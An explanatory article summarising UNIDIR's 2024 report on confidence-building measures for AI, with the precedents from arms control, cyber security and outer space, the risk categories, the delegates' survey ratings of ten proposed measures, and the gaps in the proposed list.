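# UNIDIR's 2024 report on confidence-building measures for artificial intelligence

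## What the report is and how it came about

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a report by Ioana Puscas, a researcher on AI at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). It covers confidence-building measures (CBMs), which are voluntary steps, not legally binding, that States take to reduce mistrust, misreading and the risk of escalation. Puscas asks which CBMs might suit AI, lists ten candidates and records what a group of government delegates thought of them. The subtitle, *A Multilateral Perspective*, distinguishes the report from the 2022 paper that began the project and has the same main title.

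UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the UN, based in Geneva and funded by voluntary contributions. It does research and brings diplomats and experts together, but cannot make decisions on behalf of States. The report is dated 31 July 2024 in the institute's list of the year's publications (UNIDIR, 2025). Besides UNIDIR's core funders, Microsoft and nine governments (the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Switzerland, Norway, the Netherlands, Czechia and South Korea) paid for the institute's work on AI. The United States, China and Russia are not among the nine. According to a note at the front, the views are Puscas's own and need not match those of the UN, UNIDIR or the sponsors. Puscas adds that even the list of ten measures does not necessarily reflect a UNIDIR position.

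The report covers AI in international peace and security "in a broad sense", which Puscas says is "not limited to an application area, to military uses only". Her proposals include public money for civilian research on AI safety and efforts to stop people misusing AI in biology. She includes only uses of AI that bear on international security, so a biased hiring tool, for instance, would fall outside the scope. Readers could easily mistake it for a report on military AI, probably because the project began with that focus. In December 2022 Puscas announced a study of military applications specifically, reasoning that researchers had already done more on civilian safety. By October 2023 she was writing about international peace and security at large.

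The project began from a gap in multilateral diplomacy, where Puscas found that nobody had discussed at length what a CBM for AI would contain or who would take part in it. States had raised CBMs in Geneva, where they discuss autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without further human action) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Since 2017 these discussions have taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a UN format in which government experts discuss one subject under a set mandate. CBMs were on the group's timetable by March 2023, and States that agreed on little else supported them for different reasons. Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement, among others, wanted CBMs alongside a binding treaty and warned against using them as a substitute for one. Russia and Türkiye treated them as worth having in their own right. The United Kingdom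 told the group that a binding instrument could not replace CBMs, and that States would need CBMs to put any such instrument into practice. It was therefore hard to tell from a State's support for CBMs what it would accept.

### How a confidence-building measure is meant to work

Puscas takes her definition of confidence-building measures (CBMs) from the UN's disarmament office, which describes them as planned procedures for preventing hostilities, averting escalation, easing military tension and building trust between countries. One State can adopt a CBM alone, or two or more can agree on one. A CBM usually doesn't resolve the underlying dispute; two States can disagree over a border for decades and still warn each other of military exercises near it. Puscas (2022) pointed out in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the project's framing paper, that a CBM also doesn't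 have to limit how a State develops AI.

A State can see what a rival's forces do but has to guess why. When the two distrust each other, the cautious guess is that the intent is hostile, because underrating a threat seems more dangerous than overrating it. So the State prepares for an attack, the rival sees the preparations and does the same, and two governments that both wanted to avoid a fight have moved closer to one. A confidence-building measure (CBM) interrupts this cycle by giving each side more information, giving it someone to ask, or making ambiguous events less frequent. Over time, each notice that a State gives as promised also provides its rival with a little more evidence for interpreting the next surprise.

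In an invented case, State A operates an uncrewed patrol vessel that steers itself. One night its navigation system fails and it drifts towards the waters of State B, a rival. B's duty commander sees a naval vessel approaching and gets no answer by radio, because nobody is aboard. The drift looks to the commander like a deliberate probe of B's defences, so B sends a ship to disable the vessel. A's headquarters sees this as an unprovoked attack. Each side then has a grievance and a reason to send more ships.

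A transparency measure gives other States information. If A had announced the exercise in advance, with its dates and area, and had published what its uncrewed vessels do when they lose contact with base, B's commander would have an innocent explanation to weigh against the hostile one, and some means of checking it. For example, if A's stated policy is that a vessel cuts its engine on losing contact, the commander could check whether the vessel is drifting at the speed of the current or still under power.

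A cooperation measure sets up joint activity, such as contact points, consultations or training. Here B's commander would call a named officer in A, who would confirm the fault, give the last known position and ask for a few hours to send a tug. The call can help even if nobody foresaw this fault, and it will go faster if the two navies have rehearsed it.

A constraint measure explicitly limits a capability or a behaviour. If A and B had agreed to keep autonomous vessels thirty nautical miles from each other's waters, the fault would have occurred further out, and at a drift of two knots A would have had fifteen hours to recover the vessel before it reached B's waters. A ban on arming such vessels would also have helped, because B could have waited to see what happened at less risk.

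All of this assumes that A is honest and intends to keep its word. An announced exercise can be cover for a real probe, and the officer on the telephone can be stalling. In the framing paper, Puscas named selective implementation, deception and policy changes after a shift in domestic politics as common problems with CBMs. The measures are voluntary, which has at times made States more willing to join but also makes it hard to verify that they carry them out. B's commander still has to decide whether to believe A's explanation, probably based on A's past record.

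Puscas distinguishes transparency and cooperation measures, which call on States to take certain actions, from constraint measures, which call on them to avoid certain actions. Because a promise to announce every exercise is also a ban on unannounced ones, she counts a measure as a constraint only where the original wording explicitly sets a limit. By this definition, constraints have been rarer in multilateral agreements, and States have accepted them mostly in bilateral or regional deals. A single subject can also produce more than one kind of measure. When a State publishes how it conducts legal reviews (its checks that a new weapon can be used in line with international law), it takes a transparency measure, and when it pays to train other States' reviewers, it takes a cooperation measure.

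The vessel example resembles a real proposal. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American specialists in military technology, suggested an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. As Puscas describes it, the agreement would set rules of acceptable behaviour for autonomous military systems, have States share information about where they deploy them, and open channels for consultation between armed forces, which is roughly one measure of each kind.

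### The framing paper and the risk study

Puscas produced three publications in under twenty months: the framing paper of 19 December 2022, a study of risks on 12 October 2023, and the 2024 report. The framing paper set out two phases of work, first mapping the risks and then looking for CBMs to address them. Puscas also argued that AI could make military encounters below the threshold of war more likely to escalate. Such encounters, in disputed territory for example, seldom go further because human commanders tend to use their discretion and look for a way out. An automated system may be less flexible even when it works as intended. Competition adds to the danger if it leads armed forces to cut testing short.

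The second phase was narrower than planned. In 2022 Puscas expected dialogues with many kinds of participants, and mentioned academic institutions and industry as possible parties to the process. The 2024 report describes a consultation with State delegates and an internal workshop of UNIDIR's own experts, but no session with companies. Its findings on what is feasible are therefore about governments, although private firms build much of the technology.

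For the risk study, *AI and International Security* (2023), Puscas read the technical and strategic literature and interviewed seven experts. She focused on the risks that AI might set off accidents or escalation in armed conflict, have other effects that States struggle to contain, or worsen relations between States. She sorted these risks into two groups.

One group consists of risks of the technology itself:

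- Safety risks are failures that nobody intended. A vision system that has learned to recognise ships from thousands of images may miss one when the weather changes. In one of the study's scenarios, a surveillance drone loses its bearings over broken terrain and strays across a contested border at a tense moment.
- Cybersecurity risks come from deliberate attacks. Researchers have printed a plastic turtle that an image classifier took for a rifle. Puscas imagines an intruder who tampers with the labels in a combat drone's data, so that the drone reports civilian buses as military vehicles and its operators, seeing a high confidence score, approve the strike.
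- Human–machine interaction risks arise from the way people use a system, even one with no technical fault. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three people. Operators had ten seconds to overrule the computer, confusing displays and too little training, and they trusted the system.

The other group consists of risks to global security:

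- Miscalculation means acting on a wrong reading of an adversary or a battlefield. An AI tool that summarises intelligence from biased or planted material can give commanders a false picture, and a polished display may make them less inclined to doubt it.
- Escalation can be intended or not. In another scenario, an air defence system mistakes an unusual glare on the horizon for incoming missiles and begins to fire interceptors eight seconds later. Other States' warning systems then detect a real launch.
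- Proliferation covers the spread both of weapons and of AI itself. Research from 2022 showed that commercial and open-source software could design new molecules, many of them toxic. Once someone has written AI software, others can adapt it at very little cost.

These examples vary in strength as evidence. The Patriot shootings happened, the turtle and the molecules come from published research, and the drone, the buses and the glare are hypothetical scenarios Puscas wrote to show how an incident might unfold. She is open about this, and concedes in her conclusion that the worst cases remain partly speculative. The study is also three years old and discusses language models of GPT-4's generation. Its technical detail has aged, though the six categories seem to have held up better.

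Puscas insists that the two groups of risks are connected. State A's drifting vessel begins as a safety failure, leads B's commander to miscalculate, and may end in escalation. A State can do a good deal on its own to prevent the initial failure by testing its systems and training its crews. Confidence-building measures have most to offer later in the sequence, when the outcome depends on what another government believes. Puscas used the categories as a basis for her consultation with States, but she did not match each of the ten proposed measures to the risks it would reduce.

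### Why national strategies are not enough

Puscas treats national AI strategies that commit a State to safe and responsible use as an early form of confidence-building measure, because they signal that the State means to avoid accidents and unintended escalation. The first item on her list is to encourage more States to write them. UNIDIR has since helped States draft them, most recently through its *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI in Security and Defence* (2026).

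She objects that a strategy is only one State's account of itself and does not in itself build trust between adversaries. It opens no channel of communication, gives the two sides no common vocabulary for the risks that worry them, and does not settle how they would handle an incident involving an AI system. B's commander could have read all of A's strategy and still not know whether the vessel on the radar had broken down or which number to call. Puscas had raised further doubts in the framing paper. Most States had no AI strategy at the time, and few had one for defence. A strategy is also less effective if rivals do not share its standards, and even a system built to the highest standard can fail in a conflict, with consequences that nobody foresaw.

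Puscas bases her view of what States could add partly on a comparison of the CBMs that States have agreed in other fields, including cyber security, outer space and biological weapons. She also draws on a closed workshop that UNIDIR held at the end of May 2024 with delegates from every UN regional group, and on a survey in which participants scored her proposals for political feasibility and expected effect.

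## What confidence-building measures have done in other fields

For centuries, states have taken steps to calm their rivals, but the term "confidence-building measure" entered diplomacy only in the 1970s. Puscas starts her comparison with the Cold War, when governments mainly feared a surprise attack, or an accident that looked like one.

### From the hotline to the Vienna Document

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline, one wire and one radio telegraph circuit that let their leaders reach each other directly in a crisis. They used it several times, including during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted military activities in international waters and had provisions on giving notice of naval exercises.

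In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 States agreed to exchange information about major military activities, give notice of them and let others observe them, all on a voluntary basis. The Stockholm Document of 1986 added verifiable measures and limited the number of troops in some activities. The Vienna Document of 1990 covered on-site inspections and a yearly exchange of military information.

Puscas uses the 1999 edition of the Vienna Document as her example of a constraint measure. It limited how many exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks a State could hold over three calendar years, and how many with more than 13,000 troops or 300 tanks it could hold in a single year. An army can use a large exercise to gather an invasion force near a border, and the neighbours may not find out until late. If large exercises are rare, the neighbours have to guess at their purpose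 less often, and an exercise that exceeds the limit is itself a warning. The limits also suited inspection, because inspectors can count tanks.

It is hard to say how much these agreements achieved. Leaders used the hotline in two wars, which suggests they found it worth having, but nobody knows how the 1973 war would have gone without it. The Vienna Document failed more obviously. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 while a later edition was in force, and both countries had accepted it. But a CBM is meant to prevent wars that neither side wants, so it could hardly have stopped an invasion that one side had planned.

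### Biological weapons, cyber security and outer space

Puscas then sorts the measures that States have agreed to in three other fields. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, submit reports on standard forms. For cyber security, she draws on UN groups and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include the United States and Russia. For outer space, she uses a 2013 report by a UN expert group and the 2023 recommendations of the UN Disarmament Commission.

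| Field | Transparency measures | Cooperation measures |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Declarations of laboratories, defence research, disease outbreaks, laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories | Contacts between scientists, including joint research (deleted in 2011) |
| Cyber security | Exchanges of national strategies, lists of terms, views on incidents and reports of software flaws | Contact points, consultations, simulated emergencies and training |
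| Outer space | Exchanges of space policies and figures for military spending; notice of launches, risky manoeuvres and dangerous re-entries; visits to launch sites | Consultations, and training and technology for developing countries |

Some of these measures are very modest. For instance, States had no agreed vocabulary for cyber security, so the OSCE asked them to submit lists of their national terms with definitions, hoping to produce a common glossary later.

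The typology has only one entry for constraint measures, the Vienna Document. Its regional scope fits Puscas's view that explicit limits are rare in multilateral forums. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025) describes measures that limit military activities as the hardest to negotiate.

The pattern is plausible, but the typology is weak evidence for it. Puscas says that her list is not exhaustive, so the number of entries cannot show how common each kind is. States have also accepted limits in global forums more often than the typology suggests, though usually under another name. The Biological Weapons Convention is itself a ban that States agreed worldwide, and the forms exist to reassure members that others are complying. In 2015 States also endorsed eleven voluntary norms for cyberspace, including one, cited by Pawlak (2026) in *A UN Effect?*, that they should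 not intentionally damage critical infrastructure. That is an explicit multilateral limit on behaviour, but diplomats call it a norm. A government that wants a worldwide limit on some use of AI may do better to propose a norm or a treaty than a CBM.

### A test for whether others can check a measure

The 2013 report on outer space also contains a test that Puscas recommends for CBMs in general. The test is to ask who, what, why, when and how, both about carrying out the measure and about demonstrating that a State has done so. One measure the expert group had recommended was that States announce planned launches. Suppose that State A is about to launch a weather satellite and that State B, a rival, watches for missiles.

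| Question | Carrying out the measure | Demonstrating it |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | A's space agency sends the notice. | B, or any other State with suitable radar or satellites, can confirm the launch. |
| What? | The notice gives the site, the date and hours, and the direction of flight. | A rocket left that site in those hours and flew in that direction. |
| Why? | B's early-warning crew will be less likely to take the rocket for a missile. | B can rely on the next notice only if it knows that earlier ones were accurate. |
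| When? | A sends the notice some days ahead, and again if the date slips. | B checks on the day, and at the end of the year looks for launches that A did not announce. |
| How? | A uses a contact point that both States named in advance. | B compares the notice with its own tracking data. |

The right-hand column is easy to fill in because a rocket launch is hard to hide. Now suppose A announces that it has retrained the image-recognition software on its uncrewed patrol vessels and tested it in bad weather. A can say who did the work, what they changed and when, but B can check almost none of it because the vessels look and move as they did before. A could invite B's officers to a demonstration, but they could not tell whether the vessels at sea run the same software. B could check a notice that the vessels will exercise in a given area on given dates nearly as well as it could check the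 launch notice. The test is therefore useful for AI mainly because it separates promises about visible events from promises about what happens inside a computer.

### What happened after States had agreed

The space group's measures started with strong political support. According to the Secure World Foundation's *UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on Space TCBMs Fact Sheet* (2014), the group's experts came from 15 countries, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, and they reached consensus. In their report, published by the United Nations, they wrote that voluntary measures should complement the space treaties, several of which already require some transparency. The UN General Assembly welcomed the result in resolution 68/50 and encouraged States to implement it.

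A decade later, UNIDIR experts at an internal workshop Puscas convened said the space process had stalled. States had spent a long time trying to agree on implementation plans because each wanted to protect what it considered national security information. Meanwhile, companies with investments in space to protect worked out best practices among themselves, which the workshop summary calls "unofficial CBMs".

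The experts also criticized the measures under the Biological Weapons Convention, finding that States had submitted few forms, and irregularly. Some governments lack trained staff, but the experts considered unwillingness the bigger and more persistent problem. Even forms submitted on time can create doubts instead of removing them. A State may declare that little has changed while its biotechnology industry visibly grows, or it may send wrong information because two ministries failed to communicate, and suspicious readers cannot easily tell such mistakes from deception. Critics have also warned repeatedly that scientific advances may make the forms outdated. Puscas gives no figures for returns, so it is unclear from her account how low participation is or whether it has improved.

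Confidence-building measures in cyber security depend almost entirely on what States report about themselves, because outsiders can see little of a State's capabilities. Many technicians who handle cyber incidents thought diplomats were relabelling standards that technicians had already used for some time. The experts nevertheless saw political value in bringing States together, and counted taking part in the UN talks as a confidence-building measure in itself.

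They were more encouraging about whether States keep voluntary promises. Governments had met stern political reactions when they suddenly dropped a practice of many years, such as reporting to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which suggests that habit creates an obligation of sorts. The example is not ideal, because binding agreements require much of that reporting, and other States may have been reacting to a breach of law.

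All of this summarizes what specialists told each other in a closed meeting. Their informed opinion agrees with the general reputation of these regimes, but Puscas does not present it as a measurement. She also says that the typology does not try to assess whether the measures succeeded.

Pleil's study of cyber CBMs, which the European think tank Interface published in December 2025, is more systematic. It uses documents and expert interviews to trace what States have done about the measures of six organisations. The OSCE began work on its measures in 2012 and now has 16. The Organization of American States started in 2017 and has 11, and the UN has adopted eight since 2023. The ASEAN Regional Forum, which brings together Asian and Pacific governments, adopted a work plan in 2015, began to implement it in 2018 and relies mostly on workshops. The Economic Community of West African States agreed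 three measures in 2024 and had yet to implement them.

Pleil's main finding is that States find it easier to write a CBM than to carry one out. Negotiators looked for wording that everyone could accept and left the details for later. Progress is easiest to track on measures that call for a specific step, such as naming a contact point, and regional secretariats often publish it. What States have done about vaguer measures is often hard to find out. Many activities consist of training or depend on it, because a government without cyber specialists has nobody to name as a contact. Pleil also found that some measures do little alone and work better in combination. For example, a directory of contact points is more useful if the people in it have met and practised.

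Pleil separates explicit implementation, where a State acts because of a CBM, from implicit implementation, where it does something helpful for its own reasons. Naming a contact point is explicit, while writing a national cyber security strategy is usually implicit, since most governments want one anyway. She warns that counting every helpful act as implementation would overstate what CBMs have done. The warning applies equally to AI, where governments publish strategies for many reasons and could later present them as confidence-building.

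Even this study only records activity. It can show that a State named a contact point, but not that anyone trusted that State more or that a call prevented a crisis. Pleil argues that dialogue is itself a core outcome and that CBMs should not be judged only by visible outputs. That may well be right, but if a meeting counts as a success because it took place, it is hard for a CBM to fail. There is also no obvious set of disasters to compare against. Pleil notes that the false-flag operations she discusses, in which one attacker poses as another, have not escalated a conflict, so the absence of a cyber war is weak evidence that the measures worked.

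### Whether the lessons carry over to AI

Puscas thinks that older CBMs can show where States with different interests have found common language, but that they may be poor templates for AI because of its complexity, scalability and many uses. The Cold War measures dealt with troops, ships and tanks, whereas AI is largely software. Cyber security is where governments have the most experience of building confidence about software.

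Pleil explains why the older methods of checking work badly in cyberspace. Anyone can copy malicious code and send it around the world within seconds, so counting it is of little use. States have not agreed on what a "cyberweapon" is. An inspector would need access to a government's systems and might discover weaknesses the government wants to keep secret. Some attackers break in through a legitimate service and use the administrative software already on the machine, which leaves an inspector with no weapon to find.

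Budgets are not much better as evidence, because defenders and attackers in cyber security buy many of the same tools. For conventional forces, by contrast, spending figures can hint at whether a State favours attack or defence, and the UN has run a reporting system for military spending since 1981. Pleil sees some value in personnel figures, such as which skills a State is hiring for, if other States read them alongside what they know about its military units. She also points out that governments admit international inspectors to nuclear facilities, so intrusive checks are conceivable. So far States have adopted cyber CBMs without any dedicated means of verification, which she attributes to a lack of practical methods and political will.

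AI shares most of these difficulties and adds to them. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, observes that outsiders struggle to judge whether a weapon contains an AI system, how mature the system is and what it is for. Even the system's developers may be unable to explain a particular output. Private companies lead AI development, so a government's reports may cover only part of what its armed forces could soon acquire.

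Romansky nevertheless thinks that CBMs can work for military AI. She argues that verification isn't strictly necessary, and that exchanging information can produce results if States focus on how they behave and communicate, for instance through hotlines or regular talks. She finds some support in cyber security, which shows that States can set guidelines for a technology that spreads fast, has civilian and military uses and has no central owner. She does not claim it is an exact template, since AI systems can act autonomously and develop in ways their makers did not foresee.

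The returns under the Biological Weapons Convention are a hard case for this argument. States exchange this information without verification, and UNIDIR's experts thought that the returns sometimes damaged trust. The hotline fits the argument much better, because a government can find out whether it works by using it and seeing whether someone answers with useful information. A declaration about a laboratory or an AI model does not give the other side that kind of experience. Romansky's claim therefore seems sound for contact points and consultations, but much weaker for published accounts of how a State tests its systems.

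Her main model for governing military AI is the European Union's AI Act, which she recommends because it focuses on risks, involves many kinds of participants and provides for oversight. The Act is binding law that EU courts can enforce, and it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. It may help States decide which risks to discuss, but it is not evidence that rivals will keep voluntary promises about their armed forces.

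Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025) also turn to cyber policy, presenting it as a blueprint for governing AI in *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, a report for the Paris Peace Forum. UNIDIR returned to the question in September 2026 with *From Cyberspace to AI*, a paper on applying the norms of responsible State behaviour in cyberspace to military AI. It looks for lessons on cooperation, accountability and confidence-building. The paper is narrower than Puscas's report because it covers only military uses, but it also covers norms, and therefore a kind of limit that her typology largely leaves out.

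The cyber precedent also shows how slowly States can reach such agreements. The UN working group on the subject finished in July 2025, ending a cycle of negotiations that had begun 21 years earlier. *UN Norms* (2026), a commentary on Wired-Gov, judged that the group's final report added little that was new. A permanent UN mechanism has since replaced the group. Pleil dates the UN's own cyber CBMs to 2023, more than ten years after the OSCE started on its regional set. Critics already worry about outdated reporting forms in biology, and AI changes faster. An AI reporting form that took as long to negotiate would probably be out of date by the time it was adopted, unless States wrote it in general terms or agreed from the start to keep revising it.

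## The ten proposed measures and how States rated them

Puscas listed ten possible measures to give diplomats something concrete to discuss. She deliberately mixed broad ideas with narrow ones, and hoped States would use the list to test how much cooperation they were ready for. Six measures have two options for carrying them out and four have one, which makes sixteen options. A government can carry out some of these options alone, such as writing a national AI strategy. Others, such as a new Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), need many States to agree.

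At UNIDIR's May 2024 workshop, the State delegates scored every option on the list twice, once for acceptability (political acceptance and feasibility) and once for impact (the positive effect they expected). On both scales, 1 meant none, 2 low, 3 moderate and 4 high. UNIDIR had sent the delegates a working paper on types of CBM in advance. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what was said but not reveal who said it. The averages were as follows.

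| Measure | Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. National AI strategies | Publicly commit to writing one | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| | Share best practices on writing them | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 2. Common definitions and standards for AI safety | Working-level exchanges between national experts | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| | A new international mechanism, such as an intergovernmental forum | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 3. Legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons | Publish general information on methods and steps | 3.0 | 3.3 |
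| | Fund or sponsor training for reviewers | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 4. Military-to-military dialogue | Regular talks on scenarios that may escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| | Talks on uses other than weapons, and their risks | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 5. Civilian research on AI safety and cybersecurity | Strengthen research in academic centres at home | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| | Track II exchanges between scientists and other experts | 3.5 | 3.2 |
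| 6. Measures for particular applications or domains | Agree on priorities, unacceptable risks and principles, for example in a joint declaration | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 7. A measure for autonomous weapons | Code of conduct with red lines and ways to avoid escalation | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 8. AI testing and evaluation | Publish best practices and lessons learned | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 9. Non-proliferation and deliberate misuse | Strengthen domestic controls | 3.3 | 3.3 |
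| | Convene experts and raise awareness in other disarmament bodies | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 10. A GGE on CBMs for AI | Establish one, for example under the General Assembly | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Puscas calls these results illustrative and warns that a larger group might have answered differently. She does not say how many States took part or name them, so readers cannot tell whether they included the United States, China or Russia. This matters a great deal for measures meant to reassure rivals. Without the number of States, small gaps between ratings are also hard to interpret. If only ten delegates voted, one of them changing a 3 to a 4 would raise an average by 0.1.

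An average can also obscure how divided voters were. Ten lukewarm voters who give five 2s and five 3s average 2.5, but so do ten sharply divided voters who give five 1s and five 4s. The proposed GGE scored exactly 2.5 for acceptability. The published charts use shading to show the spread of votes but don't give vote counts, though Puscas mentions that some respondents gave new international mechanisms high scores.

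The impact scores record what diplomats in one room expected to happen, and nobody had tried most of these measures for AI. Some participants said they had considered feasibility and real benefit in the current context when answering, so political doubts may have lowered the impact scores as well as the feasibility scores. For example, a delegate who expects a new GGE to stall has reason to rate it low on both scales.

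### Acceptable measures and effective ones

Puscas discusses individual scores but does not average or group them, so the following calculations from her figures are not her own. The unweighted means of the sixteen options are about 3.25 for acceptability and 3.24 for impact, so delegates rated the list slightly above moderate overall on both. The means are this close only because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Nine options scored higher on impact, six scored higher on acceptability, and one scored the same on both.

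The agreement on particular applications, the code of conduct, the international safety mechanism and the GGE would each involve a political commitment or a new institution. These four options average 2.88 for acceptability and 3.15 for impact, while the four on national strategies and civilian research average 3.53 and 3.13. Delegates therefore expected about the same impact from both groups, but found the options on strategies and research easier to accept. This fits Puscas's conclusion that States differ mostly over how far they are willing to commit.

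How acceptable delegates found an option was a poor guide to how well they thought it would work. Without the GGE, which came last on both scales, the two scores have a correlation of about 0.1 across the other fifteen options, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

The agreement on particular applications has the highest impact score, 3.6, but ranks eleventh for acceptability. It is also the option most likely to contain an explicit limit, because Puscas suggests that States could promise not to use AI in certain contexts. In the 2022 framing paper, Puscas gave nuclear operations as an example of a field where States might constrain it. Delegates thus seem to have expected most from a kind of measure that is rare among older multilateral CBMs. But the option also includes an easier step, a joint statement on which risks are worst. A delegate could have given the option a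 4 with only that statement in mind, so the score doesn't show that delegates supported bans.

Puscas ranks military talks among the highest-scoring measures for both acceptability and impact. The talks on escalation scenarios did come second for impact, but five options scored higher on acceptability: the two on national strategies, Track II exchanges, publishing lessons from testing, and expert meetings on misuse. None of the five requires a State to discuss its military doctrine with a rival's officers. Her emphasis is easier to defend when the two scores are taken together, since only the scenario talks and the expert meetings on misuse reached 3.4 on each. The option doesn't specify who would talk to whom. Allies can hold such talks easily, but rivals have more to gain from them, and the average doesn't show which of these delegates had in mind.

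Delegates were more willing to publish lessons from testing (3.5) than information about legal reviews (3.0), although both would be voluntary and the proposal on legal reviews lets States protect sensitive details. This is probably because a State can choose which lessons to publish, whereas describing its legal reviews means describing how its officials reach decisions. Training other countries' legal reviewers scored better on both scales than publishing information about legal reviews. Puscas takes this as a sign that States want to strengthen reviews even if they would rather not discuss their own.

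Expert meetings on misuse scored slightly higher than stronger domestic controls. Puscas suggests that States may want to learn from each other, or may already be confident in their controls at home. The gaps are only 0.2 and 0.1, perhaps too small to need explaining. If they do, a simpler explanation may be that sending experts to a meeting is easier than changing export rules or policing.

Strengthening domestic civilian research has the survey's widest gap between acceptability (3.3) and impact (2.8). A rival government learns little new about a country's intentions from its university laboratories, though better safety research could well prevent accidents. The code of conduct scored 3.0 for acceptability and 3.2 for impact. Puscas suspects that some States were reluctant to support it because they want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and feared that backing a voluntary code would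 weaken their position.

### The arguments at the workshop

Delegates generally agreed that CBMs would be useful for AI, partly because States can start discussing them before anyone has regulated the technology. They were less sure where to hold the talks. Some pointed to the success of regional CBMs in cyber security. They also noted that some States were already leading AI initiatives outside the UN, and asked whether the UN should be the main forum.

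Supporters of a UN process replied that without global norms malicious actors could "move to other countries that do not have constraints". They also feared that small groups would develop local ideas of standards and risk that would be "impossible" to turn into common ones later. Experience in cyber security counts against this second argument, because the UN agreed its own measures years after the OSCE had, and both sets include contact points. The argument about malicious actors is stronger, but it supports rules that every State enforces, and a voluntary CBM agreed at the UN would leave gaps too. Most of the discussion treated regional and UN processes as complementary.

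There was also disagreement about how many forums diplomats can cope with. Some thought States should avoid "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions", while others thought that parallel processes could coexist and might be unavoidable for such a complicated subject. Puscas uses this to explain the poor scores for a GGE and a new safety mechanism, adding that small delegations lack the staff to attend everything. She warns against reading the scores as a rejection of cooperation on safety, since exchanges between national experts scored better than a new mechanism on both scales.

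The complaint about duplication has some merit. Romansky counted at least eight initiatives on military AI or autonomous weapons by 2024, and warned that overlapping efforts strain participants' capacity and let governments choose the forum that suits them. She also found that several African and Asian States had taken part in none of them. A new UN group would add to the strain, but it might also be the only one of these processes open to some of the governments that the others have not included.

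Another objection was that AI has no agreed definition and is not one distinct technology, which makes it hard for States to agree measures for it. The reply was that States developed CBMs for outer space without ever defining a space weapon. This is a good answer for measures that depend on a visible event. A State can announce a launch without defining a space weapon, and two navies can discuss an uncrewed vessel's behaviour without settling whether its software counts as AI. The answer is less convincing for limits, because a State that promises not to use AI for some purpose has to know which software the promise covers. However, Romansky cites long discussions of definitions, "to little or no avail", as one reason why international talks have stagnated. Instead of waiting for a general definition, States could define only the systems that a particular measure covers.

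Some delegates worried that discussing CBMs would overemphasise AI's risks and neglect its benefits. They mentioned better awareness on the battlefield, possibly better protection of civilians, and AI's role in development. They thought security talks should deal with specific risks, such as malicious use or the effect of AI on certain weapons. The worry is fair for measures that limit what States may do with AI, but it hardly applies to most of the proposed measures, since publishing a strategy or training a reviewer doesn't stop anyone from using AI.

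Delegates separately discussed capacity-building, meaning help for States that lack expertise or technology. Several supported a call to "close the gaps" between States at the forefront of AI and the rest. They wanted a process that included the Global South and countries that don't develop AI, and that offered more help than earlier processes had. They also argued that States with trained people are better able to carry out the measures they agree to, and that some voluntary measures may later become binding law. A government without experts could then be bound by rules it had little part in shaping.

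Participants also proposed that States begin by explaining how they see the risks, with advice from scientists and contact with industry. One speaker hoped for a definition of risk that "is the same for everyone". Such a definition would be hard for rival States to agree on, and Puscas recommends more modest steps, such as closer work on single themes and table-top exercises in which delegates talk through a concrete scenario.

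### What the list leaves out

None of the sixteen options is a crisis line, a network of contact points or a duty to notify others of incidents. This is surprising, because Puscas includes contact points for both cyber security and outer space in her comparison of older measures. In the hypothetical case of the drifting patrol vessel, regular military talks might have taught State B how State A's vessels behave when they lose contact, but B's commander needed to call somebody in A that night.

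Puscas mentions an incident reporting mechanism or database as an example of a narrow safety measure, and one of her options would have academics share best practices for incident reporting. Workshop participants also suggested incident reporting, or some way to signal that a system had behaved unexpectedly. But delegates never scored it as a measure for governments, and they did not score the International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, which Puscas had described in the framing paper. A hotline was not on the list either, so the survey cannot show whether States would have rejected one or preferred it to the measures they rated.

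A workshop held by OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab had already proposed both hotlines and incident sharing. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) published the results in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings*. The participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, and they concentrated on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They proposed six kinds of measure, which companies or governments could carry out:

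- crisis hotlines
- sharing of incidents
- published documents on a model's intended uses, limits and test results
- watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated content
- joint exercises, including red teaming, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour in a model
- sharing of datasets and safety tests

The participants openly acknowledged the weaknesses of their ideas. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, China's military refused a hotline call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Researchers' explanations included that the Chinese military saw such measures as a disadvantage and that its officers feared blame for a mistake. A hotline is of little use if one side won't answer. Shoker and colleagues suggested that joint exercises and incident sharing could first help rivals form a common view of the risks. China and the United States have since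 agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

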